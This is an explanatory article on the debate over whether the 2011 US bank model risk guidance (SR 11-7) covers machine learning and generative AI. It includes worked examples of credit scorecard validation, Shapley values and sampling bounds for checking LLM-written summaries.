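# The debate over whether US bank model risk guidance (SR 11-7) fits machine learning and generative AI

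## What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

SR 11-7 is the usual name for the 21-page guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued on April 4, 2011. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong model, or on a sound model used for the wrong purpose. For fifteen years the guidance was the main reference for how American banks should build, check and buy the models behind their lending, trading and capital planning. During that time banks gained machine learning models that were hard to interpret and large language models that produce text, and bankers, academics and lawmakers argued over whether the guidance could cover either. The regulators withdrew it on April 17, 2026, and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and a matching OCC bulletin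 (2026).

### Three agencies and one text

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, oversees national banks, federal savings associations and the federally licensed branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees the remaining state-chartered banks. Each agency employs examiners, who inspect a bank's records and practices, question its managers and write up what they want changed.

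The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote the 2011 text together but issued it separately, so it has two numbers. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is the cover letter numbered SR 11-7. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) is Bulletin 2011-12, addressed to bank chief executives and the agency's own examining staff. It replaced a bulletin from 2000 that dealt with validation, the checking of models. The 2011 bulletin also covers how banks develop, use and govern models.

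The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, in *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, for banks with at least $1 billion in assets and for smaller banks whose use of models was significant, complex or risky. This was partly a formality. Mark Levonian, who had signed the OCC's bulletin in 2011, wrote with Kiritz and Ravitz in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (2017) that the FDIC had already been applying the guidance to its larger banks for some time.

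### What counted as a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Under the guidance, a model has three components, which take in data, process it into estimates and report those estimates in a form the business can use.

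Under the guidance's definition of a model, inputs could be partly or wholly qualitative, even an expert's judgment, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". A tool that used a loan officer's 1-to-5 rating of a borrower's management to estimate a default probability was therefore a model. A tool that took in thousands of numbers and returned a paragraph of advice would fall outside the definition.

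In a footnote, the agencies placed more qualitative approaches outside the guidance but said these "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". They did not specify what that process was. The footnote mattered little in 2011 but became important once banks had software that wrote prose, because readers could take it as proof either that such software fell outside the guidance or that the agencies still expected strict controls on it.

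The FDIC excluded tools for simple mathematical calculations from the guidance but still wanted "a reasonable control process" for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, gave the example of a spreadsheet that adds up figures, where the result is certain. It also acknowledged that AI outputs "are not always quantitative in nature", and advised banks to match their controls to the risk of the task, whether or not the AI counted as a model.

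### Effective challenge and the inventory

The guidance's central principle is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose reports the trading desk can ignore lacks influence. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a validation had led the bank to change a model or its use.

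SR 11-7 cautioned against relying only on a model's everyday users to check it, noting that users rarely challenge an output that works in their favor.

The agencies also asked each bank to keep a single firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. The inventory was to record each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions and validation dates, and the names of the people responsible for it. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate it again after any material change.

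### Validation, worked through on a scorecard

Validation had three parts: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Credit scorecards are among the simplest models a bank owns, and the example below, which uses invented coefficients, shows how the three parts differ.

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. It fits a logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

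z = −3.0 + 2.0 × U + 0.6 × M − 0.05 × H

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

U is the share of the applicant's credit card limits already in use, M is the number of missed payments in the past two years, and H is the length of the credit history in years. An applicant using half the available credit, with one missed payment and a ten-year history, gets z = −1.9 and a default probability of 13.0%. If the bank declines anyone above 15%, this applicant gets the loan. A second missed payment would raise the probability to 21.4%, and the bank would decline the application.

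**Conceptual soundness.** The validator starts with the design, asking why the developers chose these three inputs, whether published research supports them, and whether the bank built the model on branch customers but uses it for online applicants. The validator also checks the signs of the coefficients, since heavier card use and missed payments should raise the risk and a longer history should lower it. Next, the validator does a sensitivity analysis, changing an input to see how the output changes. Raising card use from 50% to 60% moves the example applicant's probability from 13.0% to 15.4%, which looks reasonable. Extreme values are more revealing. If the same applicant had a sixty-year credit history, the probability would drop to 1.2%, because the formula gives the fiftieth year as much weight as the second. A validator might well ask the developers to cap that input.

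**Ongoing monitoring** checks that the scorecard still runs as designed once it is live. If a data supplier started sending card use as 50 instead of 0.5, the formula would put nearly every applicant's default probability close to 100%, and the bank would stop lending until someone noticed. The Federal Reserve and OCC also asked banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's output aside, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. They asked for benchmarking too, which here could mean comparing the scorecard's ranking of applicants with a credit bureau's.

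**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's predictions with what happened. After two years, the bank knows which borrowers defaulted. If the model is accurate, about 130 of 1,000 borrowers scored at 13% should have defaulted. If borrowers also default independently of one another, the count should fall between roughly 109 and 151 about 95% of the time. The bank would need to explain a count of 190. The developers may have left out a factor or chosen the wrong formula, or a recession might have hit many borrowers at once. Making this comparison over a period later than the development data is called back-testing, and the agencies held that testing on data set aside during development was no substitute for it. Because two years is a long wait, they also wanted early-warning measures, such as the share of borrowers who miss their first payments.

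Now suppose the coefficient on missed payments comes out as −0.6 instead of 0.6. This can happen without any arithmetic slip. Perhaps loan officers used to approve people with missed payments only when they knew of something reassuring, such as large savings, that never entered the data. In the bank's records, those borrowers repaid unusually well. For the applicant above, the error has this effect:

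| Missed payments | Default probability, correct sign | Default probability, wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 1.3% |

A validator who reads the formula catches this error in a minute, before the bank has made any loans with the model. Sensitivity analysis also catches it, since the estimated risk falls as missed payments rise. During monitoring, the error would show up as disagreement with the credit bureau's ranking and as many overrides by loan officers who don't believe the score. A test on set-aside data could easily miss it, because the same loan officers screened those borrowers. Back-testing would expose it only after the bank had begun lending on the score alone, and even then up to two years late. Catching the error early and with little effort depends on someone being able to look at the model and see what it does.

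When validation revealed a significant deficiency, the agencies wanted the bank to stop using the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the developers had fixed the deficiency.

### Models the bank could not see inside

Many banks buy their scorecards from vendors. The Federal Reserve and OCC applied the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own, while accepting that the process might differ. They expected a bank to obtain evidence from the vendor about the model's design, test results, limitations and development data. They also expected it to justify any customization, check that the vendor's data represented the bank's customers, and monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business or ended the contract.

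When a vendor kept its code secret, the agencies suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. This works well for the faulty scorecard. The bank cannot see the −0.6, but it can submit invented applicants who differ only in their missed payments and see that the risk estimate falls as missed payments rise. Testing three inputs this way takes an afternoon, but no bank can try every combination of several hundred interacting inputs, so the validator has to guess which combinations to test.

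Another weakness of the vendor provisions was that the agencies said vendors should supply test results and disclose limitations, but addressed the guidance to banks. A large bank could write those demands into a contract, but a small bank buying a standard product had less bargaining power. The agencies still expected the small bank to choose models suited to its business, even if it employed no model developers.

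### Guidance, rules and what an examiner could do

The 2011 guidance was not law. Regulations bind banks, and an agency generally makes them by proposing them to the public and answering comments, whereas guidance describes what the agency regards as sound practice. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2011 text never said it was nonbinding and repeatedly referred to "supervisory expectations". The guidance's legality later became a separate dispute.

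In the *Interagency Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2018), the Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA, OCC and CFPB said that examiners would not criticize a bank for a "violation" of supervisory guidance. Examiners could still identify unsafe practices or weak risk management, and could cite guidance as an example of good conduct. The Federal Reserve made this position binding on itself in a 2021 rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*.

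An examiner could write, for example, that a bank had used a scorecard for two years of lending without an independent check, that losses might follow, and that SR 11-7 described what a proper check looks like. The examiner could not write that the bank had broken SR 11-7. One critic of the 2021 rule thought this distinction hard for "human beings to parse in practice", but the Federal Reserve disagreed. The Federal Reserve also declined petitioners' request to limit formal criticisms to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices, saying that examiners need to catch problems before they get that far.

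Such criticisms usually take the form of a "matter requiring attention", a written demand for correction. Under the OCC's enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023), a practice is deficient if it departs from sound risk management principles and could hurt the bank's condition, even if it breaks no rule. A bank that fails to fix the problem can face a private commitment or memorandum, and then a public order, which in most cases is enforceable in federal court.

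JPMorgan Chase received such an order in January 2013. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its trading risk limits in early 2012. The bank then introduced a new value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio might lose, and measured risk fell sharply. The bank kept the old limits, so the office could keep adding risk without breaching them. Losses passed $6 billion. Among other failings, the OCC found the bank's model risk management inadequate. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC ordered a plan that would "ensure compliance with" Bulletin 2011-12, so the guidance became mandatory for this one bank's market and price risk models.

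Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026), a law firm's memo to clients, reports that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. The OCC and FDIC (2026) have since narrowed examiners' discretion with a final rule, announced in August, that sets uniform standards for matters requiring attention and prioritizes material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

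### What the text took for granted

The 2011 provisions fit the scorecard closely because the agencies had that kind of model in mind. They assumed that a model stays the same between reviews. An annual review makes sense if the model in December is the one the validator saw in January. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted controls so that only approved people could alter the code and every change was recorded. These provisions are harder to apply to a model that retrains itself on new data each night or one that a vendor updates remotely.

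The guidance also expected banks to begin developing a model with "a clear statement of purpose", and validators judged the model against it. This suits a scorecard that estimates defaults on personal loans, but a general-purpose system that both summarizes contracts and drafts customer letters has no single purpose to test it against.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happens. A 13% default probability can be checked this way because the bank eventually sees which borrowers default. To check a model's summary of a contract, a bank must first decide what a correct summary would be.

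Finally, the guidance assumed that a model's design could be understood. The agencies wanted documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limits and its key assumptions. They recognized that banks could not fully test some models. In those cases they wanted closer attention to the model's limitations, warnings to senior management and, where needed, restrictions on use. They gave a lack of data and a lack of observable prices as examples of what might limit testing, but did not mention models whose own developers could not explain how they reached their answers.

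## Opaque machine learning and the first doubts, 2018 to 2022

Machine learning software needs far less direction from a programmer to find patterns in data than older statistical methods do. By 2018 some banks used it to detect fraud, and lenders had begun building credit scores with it. Machine learning credit models produced default probabilities, so they met the 2011 definition of a model, but they were harder to validate because nobody could check their design by reading a formula.

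### What a validator can no longer read

The scorecard in the previous section gave missed payments a single coefficient, so a validator could see at once whether the sign was right. A boosted-tree model combines many small decision trees, so it has no single coefficient for missed payments. Each tree sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions (is card use above 70%? is the credit history shorter than three years?) and moves the risk score a little up or down. The software builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. A model with 500 trees and eight end points per tree contains 4,000 separate adjustments. Missed payments might appear in half the trees, and their effect in each depends on the other questions along the same branch.

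A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. A modest network with 300 inputs and two layers of 100 units has 40,301 adjustable numbers, none of which is meaningful on its own.

A validator can still do sensitivity analysis on either model, but 300 inputs make 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. The model might treat missed payments sensibly for nearly everyone but count them in an applicant's favor when the applicant has a short credit history and no mortgage. A validator who didn't test that combination would miss the fault.

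Outcomes analysis changes much less, because the bank counts defaults the same way whatever produced the score. Testing on data held out from training also still works, and it matters more because a model with thousands of adjustable parameters can fit chance patterns in its training data, which statisticians call overfitting.

Retraining disrupts outcomes analysis. If a bank retrains its model every month and waits two years to see which borrowers default, it will have replaced the model 24 times by the time the results arrive. It can use those results to judge the retraining procedure, but not the model now making decisions.

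### A Shapley value worked by hand

Researchers developed "post-hoc" methods for estimating how much each input mattered to a finished model's output. One of the best known, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. For one applicant, a model predicts a default risk of 10% with no inputs known, 6% with income alone, 18% with card utilization alone and 20% with both. The task is to divide the 10-point rise between the two inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes:

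| Order | Income's contribution | Utilization's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −4 points | +14 points |
| Utilization first | +2 points | +8 points |
| Average | −1 point | +11 points |

The averages sum to 10 points, so the method accounts for the whole rise. That is a large part of its appeal.

Income lowers the risk by 4 points when it is added first and raises it by 2 when it is added second, but a validator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that income hardly matters. If the inputs acted separately, the risk with both would be 14% (10 − 4 + 8). The model predicts 20%, so 6 points come from the combination, and the Shapley formula gives half of them to each input. Income's −1 is therefore the sum of −4, its effect alone, and 3, its share of the combination. High earners who run up their cards may really be in trouble, or the model may have a fault. The validator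 needs to know which, but would have no reason to investigate after seeing only the −1.

Software can report interactions separately, which would recover the missing 6 points here, but a model with 300 inputs would require 44,850 pairwise figures for every applicant.

Predicting "with income alone" is also difficult because most models need a value for every input. The software typically fills in the missing inputs with values from other applicants and averages the predictions. When inputs are correlated, this can create implausible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with a forty-year credit history, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's predictions for them. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for cases similar to the applicant's, so its explanation can change with the definition of "similar".

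### Explaining a model or building a readable one

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A simplified explanation must differ from the model in some cases, because an explanation that always matched it would be the model itself. Rudin also disputed that accuracy requires opacity. Simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as most credit files.

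Agus Sudjianto, then head of corporate model risk at Wells Fargo, discussed explainable AI and the regulators' questions about it on *FRT Episode 103* (2021), a podcast episode from the Institute of International Finance, a trade group. With Zebin Yang and Aijun Zhang, Sudjianto had designed GAMI-Net, a neural network that adds up one curve per input and a limited number of two-input interactions, all of which a validator can plot. In the example above, the interaction between income and utilization would have its own chart. Because GAMI-Net combines at most two inputs in each interaction, it cannot represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

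Banks that already owned or rented an opaque model needed to know whether post-hoc explanation tools were good enough. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, told the regulators in 2021 that it was studying machine learning in lending. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford published the results with FinRegLab in 2022. They built underwriting models ranging from logistic regressions to boosted trees and neural networks, then applied tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. They tested whether the tools could identify the inputs behind a rejection and the sources of disparities between groups. Some tools did so reliably, but none was best on every test, and the results depended heavily on how people chose and used them.

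That supports banks testing an explanation tool before trusting it, rather than simply attaching a SHAP chart to a validation report. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements still found the available explanation techniques prone to inaccuracy and instability. They suggested that regulators might let banks accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, given adequate safeguards.

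### Brainard's reading of the guidance

In a letter to a federal standards body, the Bank Policy Institute (2020), which represents the largest banks, pointed out that the 2011 guidance did not mention AI. The institute cited a speech by Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, for the view that the guidance applied to AI anyway.

In that speech, *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?* (2018), Brainard counted "complex algorithms like AI" among the models that SR 11-7 covered. Reviewers who could not fully evaluate a model might recommend using it more cautiously or adding controls, such as "circuit-breakers". For example, a lender might suspend automatic approvals whenever the approval rate jumped. Brainard noted that the guidance already allowed banks to use vendor models they could not fully see, and treated the opacity of AI as partly an extension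 of that problem.

The comparison is imperfect because a vendor that keeps its code secret can usually still explain the design to a bank that asks. Brainard acknowledged that some algorithms may produce results that nobody can easily explain, including the people who created the model. Controls around such a model can limit the damage from a fault, but a validator can't use them to determine whether the model has one.

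How much a model's opacity mattered depended on its use. Brainard thought opacity might be unavoidable in fraud detection, where banks needed tools as adaptable as those criminals used. The risks were greater in consumer lending, where the law requires lenders to give rejected applicants reasons. Brainard also described an employer whose hiring tool, trained on the résumés of mostly male software developers, had excluded graduates of two women's colleges. A lending model trained on old loan files could become biased in the same way.

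Brainard was speaking personally, and the speech did not amend the guidance. A second speech, *Supporting responsible use of AI and equitable outcomes in financial services* (2021), argued that a bank could accept more opacity in a model used only to raise questions about an existing model than in one that triggered decisions automatically.

### Seventeen questions

On March 31, 2021, the three bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) issued a *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The request contained 17 questions for the public and listed SR 11-7 in its appendix of relevant guidance.

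The agencies had identified the main difficulty when they wrote that managers without insight into how a system generally works may be unable to judge with confidence how it will behave in unforeseen circumstances. Back-testing cannot show this, because it covers only circumstances that have already occurred. The agencies also observed that post-hoc methods interpret "the outputs rather than the design", and asked how banks used these methods to evaluate conceptual soundness, which is largely a judgment about design.

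The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC also asked about models that update themselves, sometimes with no human involved. They worried that an independent review might no longer describe the model in use, and that performance limits set at the start might lose their meaning. The agencies asked whether model risk principles helped or hindered checks for discrimination, and how a lender could give a rejected applicant the main reasons when AI had made the decision.

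FedFin (2021), a consultancy, noted that the agencies had not suggested any course of action once comments were in.

### What the banks answered

The FDIC received 49 comments and recorded eight staff meetings. Most banks let their trade associations respond for them, and the two main associations thought the 2011 guidance was sufficient. State Street and Cross River Bank (2021) were among the few banks that wrote under their own names, and Cross River applauded the FDIC's effort.

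The Bank Policy Institute (2021) called the guidance "generally principles-based and flexible enough to cover risks related to AI". Its members knew of no AI risk that existing frameworks could not control, and it opposed new AI regulations. It wanted the agencies to state that banks had flexibility in applying the guidance, and not to impose heavier requirements on a model merely because it was labeled AI.

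The Bank Policy Institute reported that banks were still evaluating SHAP, LIME and similar post-hoc methods. It wrote that no single technique worked for every use, and it asked the agencies not to endorse or require any. In its account, conceptual soundness rested mostly on an "intuitive understanding" of whether a method suited the task. Such an understanding is easier to have of boosted-tree methods in general than of the 4,000 adjustments in a particular model.

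The institute also explained how banks controlled self-updating models. They could simulate how far a model might drift, set limits that triggered a review, approve the retraining schedule in advance and keep an earlier version to restore. The institute admitted that logging every change was burdensome, and that banks had trouble deciding which changes were large enough to require revalidation. Banks mostly confined such models to marketing and customer interaction, and kept them out of credit origination.

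The Bank Policy Institute's evidence is weaker because banks had found the guidance workable partly by avoiding the uses to which it was hardest to apply. The institute wrote that banks might also reject a customer-facing model as too complex for consumers or regulators to understand, even when they could explain its most important drivers. Such rejections may show that the guidance was working as intended, but they are little evidence of whether a bank could validate such a model.

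The American Bankers Association (2021), whose members include small banks, agreed that SR 11-7's definition of a model covered machine learning, and it too wanted clarification instead of new rules. It blamed examiners more than the text, citing "a disconnect" between the guidance's intent and how supervisors applied it, and wanted examiners trained to review AI without being "overly academic or prescriptive". The association also listed uncertainty about regulators' expectations among the reasons banks had been slow to use AI in lending, which fits poorly with its claim that the existing framework was adequate.

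The American Bankers Association said banks were already demonstrating conceptual soundness with post-hoc methods, in which it included guardrails and ongoing monitoring. This stretches the meaning of conceptual soundness, because the 2011 guidance treated monitoring as a separate part of validation, and a guardrail constrains a model whose design may be unsound. The association's position makes sense if regulators will accept good results and tight limits in place of an understood design. The 2011 guidance allowed restrictions on models that banks could not fully test, but it did not accept results and limits as a substitute for understanding the design.

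Both associations described trouble with vendors. The Bank Policy Institute reported that some vendors resisted explaining how their AI worked, but thought banks now had enough vendors to choose from. Small banks had less choice. The American Bankers Association said they depended on "core providers", the companies that run a bank's basic account systems, and had difficulty getting even their own data from these companies.

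Advocacy groups raised a different objection, and one coalition asked the agencies to include discriminatory outcomes for consumers in the definition of model risk. A model can pass every accuracy test and still disadvantage a protected group, so their objection concerned the purpose of validation, and better explanation tools would not resolve it.

### The money-laundering exception

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to look for suspicious transactions, and many use software to flag them. Even outcomes analysis is weak for this software because, while a lender eventually learns who defaulted, a bank that reports a customer to the authorities often never learns whether the customer was a criminal.

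Banks had long disputed whether SR 11-7 should apply to anti-money-laundering and sanctions compliance. According to K2 Integrity, a consultancy, the Bank Policy Institute had asked the agencies to confirm that the guidance did not cover non-financial models, such as those that screen customers against sanctions lists. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued a statement on the issue on April 9, 2021. According to the Bank Policy Institute, the agencies emphasized that the guidance did not have the force of law and clarified that banks had flexibility in how, and how far, they applied it to anti-money-laundering tools, including those that counted as models.

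Three days later, the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA and FinCEN issued a *Request for Information and Comment* (2021) on how far model risk principles supported compliance with these laws. FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that combats financial crime. Banks wanted more clarity than the April statement had given them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Additional Clarity on Model Risk Management for BSA/AML Compliance* (2021).

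### What the agencies did with the answers

The five agencies never turned the replies into joint guidance on machine learning. The OCC published its examiner handbook in August 2021, a few weeks after comments closed. It applied the existing principles to AI and based the necessary level of explainability on a model's use and risk. In May 2022 Kevin Greenfield, the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk, told a House task force on AI that existing supervisory principles applied, and that banks needed sound controls over validation and explainability whether they built their AI or bought it.

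The CFPB settled one of the 17 questions in a circular that same month. It held that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons, and could not use the model's opacity as an excuse. Lenders therefore had a legal reason, as well as a validation reason, to make sure their explanation tools were reliable.

The 2011 principles did apply to machine learning, as bankers and regulators said. A bank had to inventory a boosted-tree credit model, have it independently reviewed and back-test it like any scorecard. But the principles did not settle what evidence the bank had to show. In 2021 the agencies asked whether evidence about a model's outputs could substitute for understanding its design, and they gave no common answer. One examiner could accept a set of SHAP charts that another rejected, and both could cite SR 11-7.

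In 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury sought public comment on many of the same subjects in its *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The Bank Policy Institute eventually changed its position too. *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the institute, in a later letter to the White House, called the 2011 guidance outdated and ill-suited to modern AI.

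## Generative AI and the campaign to repeal or revise the guidance, 2023 to early 2026

The Bank Policy Institute called the 2011 guidance flexible enough for AI in 2021, but outdated in 2025. Between those years, banks gave their employees large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and write by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. Banks used them for work ranging from writing emails to assessing credit risk, according to WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (2026).

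### Whether a summary is an estimate

The 2011 definition of a model required a quantitative output, so on a plain reading the guidance did not cover software that writes summaries of loan contracts. A lawyer could argue that it did, because a language model calculates a probability for every word that might come next, and these probabilities are quantitative estimates. But the bank never sees them or bases a decision on them, and the agencies had described a model as something that reports its estimates to the business.

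The definition also gave odd results. If an employee gives a language model a small company's accounts and asks for a description of the company's finances, the tool does not count as a model, because the answer is prose. If the employee then asks for the percentage chance that the company will default, the tool counts as a model, because the answer is a number. The software is the same in both cases, and a loan officer might rely just as heavily on either answer.

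Most banks classified AI assistants such as Microsoft Copilot as productivity software and skipped validation, which let them deploy the tools quickly, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), a commentary in the trade publication Risk.net. When Risk.net canvassed 13 banks for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026), only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The other 11, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate based on the level of risk.

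Deciding by risk resembled the OCC's 2021 handbook advice to match controls to the task, whether or not the AI counted as a model. The label "productivity tool" is a poorer guide because it doesn't indicate how much damage an error could do. For example, the same product may draft lunch invitations and summarize loan conditions.

### Text with no single right answer

If a bank decides to validate a language model that summarizes commercial loan contracts, the validator has to work from the model's outputs. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, too many for the validator to assess the design by reading it.

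Generative AI models are usually non-deterministic. The software picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so two summaries of the same contract can differ, and one may mention a prepayment fee that the other leaves out. A validator who runs each contract once can easily miss a fault that appears in one run out of twenty. The bank can often reduce the randomness, which makes the summaries more consistent, but if the most likely summary omits the fee, nearly every summary will omit it.

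Validators had dealt with randomness before, but in models whose results could be averaged, which generated summaries can't be. Banks have long valued portfolios with Monte Carlo simulations, which run thousands of random scenarios and average the results. The average stabilizes as the number of scenarios grows, and a validator can compare it with the answer from a second method.

The bank also has to write its own standard for what counts as an error. It might define a material error as a wrong amount, date or party, or the omission of a condition that lets the bank demand early repayment. Two lawyers can disagree when applying that standard to the same summary, so the measured error rate depends partly on who reviews it. The rate also applies only to the task tested, so good results on contracts are weak evidence of how well the same model will answer customer complaints.

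### What 300 clean summaries show

Here is an illustrative example. A bank draws 300 contract summaries at random, its lawyers compare them with the contracts, and they find no material errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 clean summaries would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

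The lawyers' result is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%. If the bank produces 100,000 summaries a year, about 1,000 of them could contain a material error, though the real number may be much lower.

| Summaries checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Possible errors in 100,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

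If each summary takes a lawyer twenty minutes, the first row represents 100 hours of work and the last represents 10,000 hours, or about five working years.

The calculation assumes that the sample resembles live use. If only 15 of the 300 summaries came from contracts with several amendments, finding no errors in those 15 gives an upper bound of 18% on the error rate for such contracts. That bound is more relevant if the bank then extends the tool to a division where most contracts have amendments.

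A bank might save the lawyers' time by having a second language model check every summary. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 summaries contain errors, and that the checker flags 80% of these but also 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 800 bad summaries and 4,950 good ones, and miss 200 bad ones. Whether the checker is worth using depends on its 80% catch rate, which the bank cannot estimate from its 300 clean summaries because they contain no errors. The bank would have to plant errors in some summaries, and the resulting estimate would be reliable only if the planted errors resembled real ones.

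### When the vendor changes the model

All this evidence concerns the version of the model that wrote the 300 summaries. Many banks use a vendor's language model over the internet, and the vendor can replace it with a new version. That version might be better in general but worse at amended contracts. The 1% bound applies to the new version only if the bank has a separate reason to think the two versions behave alike on this task.

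Retesting after an update can easily miss an increase in errors. If the update raised the error rate from 0.2% to 0.6%, the bank would have 400 more bad summaries in every 100,000. A fresh sample of 300 would contain no errors about one time in six, and one error or none nearly half the time. The bank could also run a fixed set of difficult contracts before and after each update, though this would catch only the kinds of fault the set was designed to test. It could negotiate for advance notice of changes or continued access to the old version, if the vendor is willing.

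The vendor provisions in the 2011 guidance offer limited help because the vendors of leading language models disclose little about their design or training data. Sensitivity analysis, the fallback when a vendor keeps its code secret, is also harder because a language model has no short list of inputs to vary. Rewording the request or moving a clause from page 3 to page 40 might change a model's summary of a document.

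In a joint letter to a federal standards center, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association recommended a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. The label would cover an agent's purpose, data dependencies and safeguards, according to FindKnowDo's summary of the letter, *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*. It could help a validator choose what to test, but it would not give the error rate on a particular bank's contracts, and a vendor could decline to provide a label.

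### Validating the application anyway

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, published a six-part framework for governing generative AI in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma wants banks to classify both the generative AI system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment. That is stricter than the case-by-case approach that Risk.net attributed to Citi.

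Sharma concedes that a foundation model, the general-purpose system underneath the applications, is difficult to validate in the traditional sense. Validation of an application can't be exhaustive either, but Sharma considers it useful because it exposes weaknesses that the bank can then contain with other controls. These include a library of approved prompts and, most importantly, a human reviewer to catch hallucinations, a language model's fluent but false statements.

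Sharma says the recommendation to validate came from "real-time testing", but the paper omits the results for confidentiality, so other banks cannot tell how many errors the framework catches. The human reviewer needs testing too. A reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice a missing condition, but reading the whole contract as well takes away most of the time saved.

The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Sharma largely agrees, but disagrees about Copilot, which the AI head would not validate at all. Sharma's position seems better for a narrow task such as contract summaries. A 1% bound is weak assurance, but a bank that has never read the 300 summaries lacks even that. It is much less clear what a validator would sample for an assistant that thousands of employees use for whatever they like.

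### What the trade groups asked for

In 2021 the Bank Policy Institute (BPI) told the National Institute of Standards and Technology that banks governed their AI models comprehensively, along the lines of the 2011 guidance. But in April 2025 BPI called for the guidance's repeal, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* (2026), a Risk.net article.

One of the institute's lawyers testified to a House subcommittee the same month about bank supervision in general. In *Testimony of Sarah Flowers*, Flowers (2025) argued that examiners turn "best practices" into requirements that are "no less binding than regulations" in practice. Flowers said banks effectively have no right of appeal because examinations are confidential. Flowers wanted examiners to issue matters requiring attention only for significant violations of law and for practices that threaten a bank's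 finances. These criticisms apply whether or not a bank uses AI.

The Bank Policy Institute did base its argument on AI in its October 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked what regulatory reforms would promote the technology. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that the institute wanted regulators to narrow the scope of the guidance, which it considered ill-suited to evaluating non-deterministic models. The institute also wanted banks to be treated comparably to their nonbank competitors, according to *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

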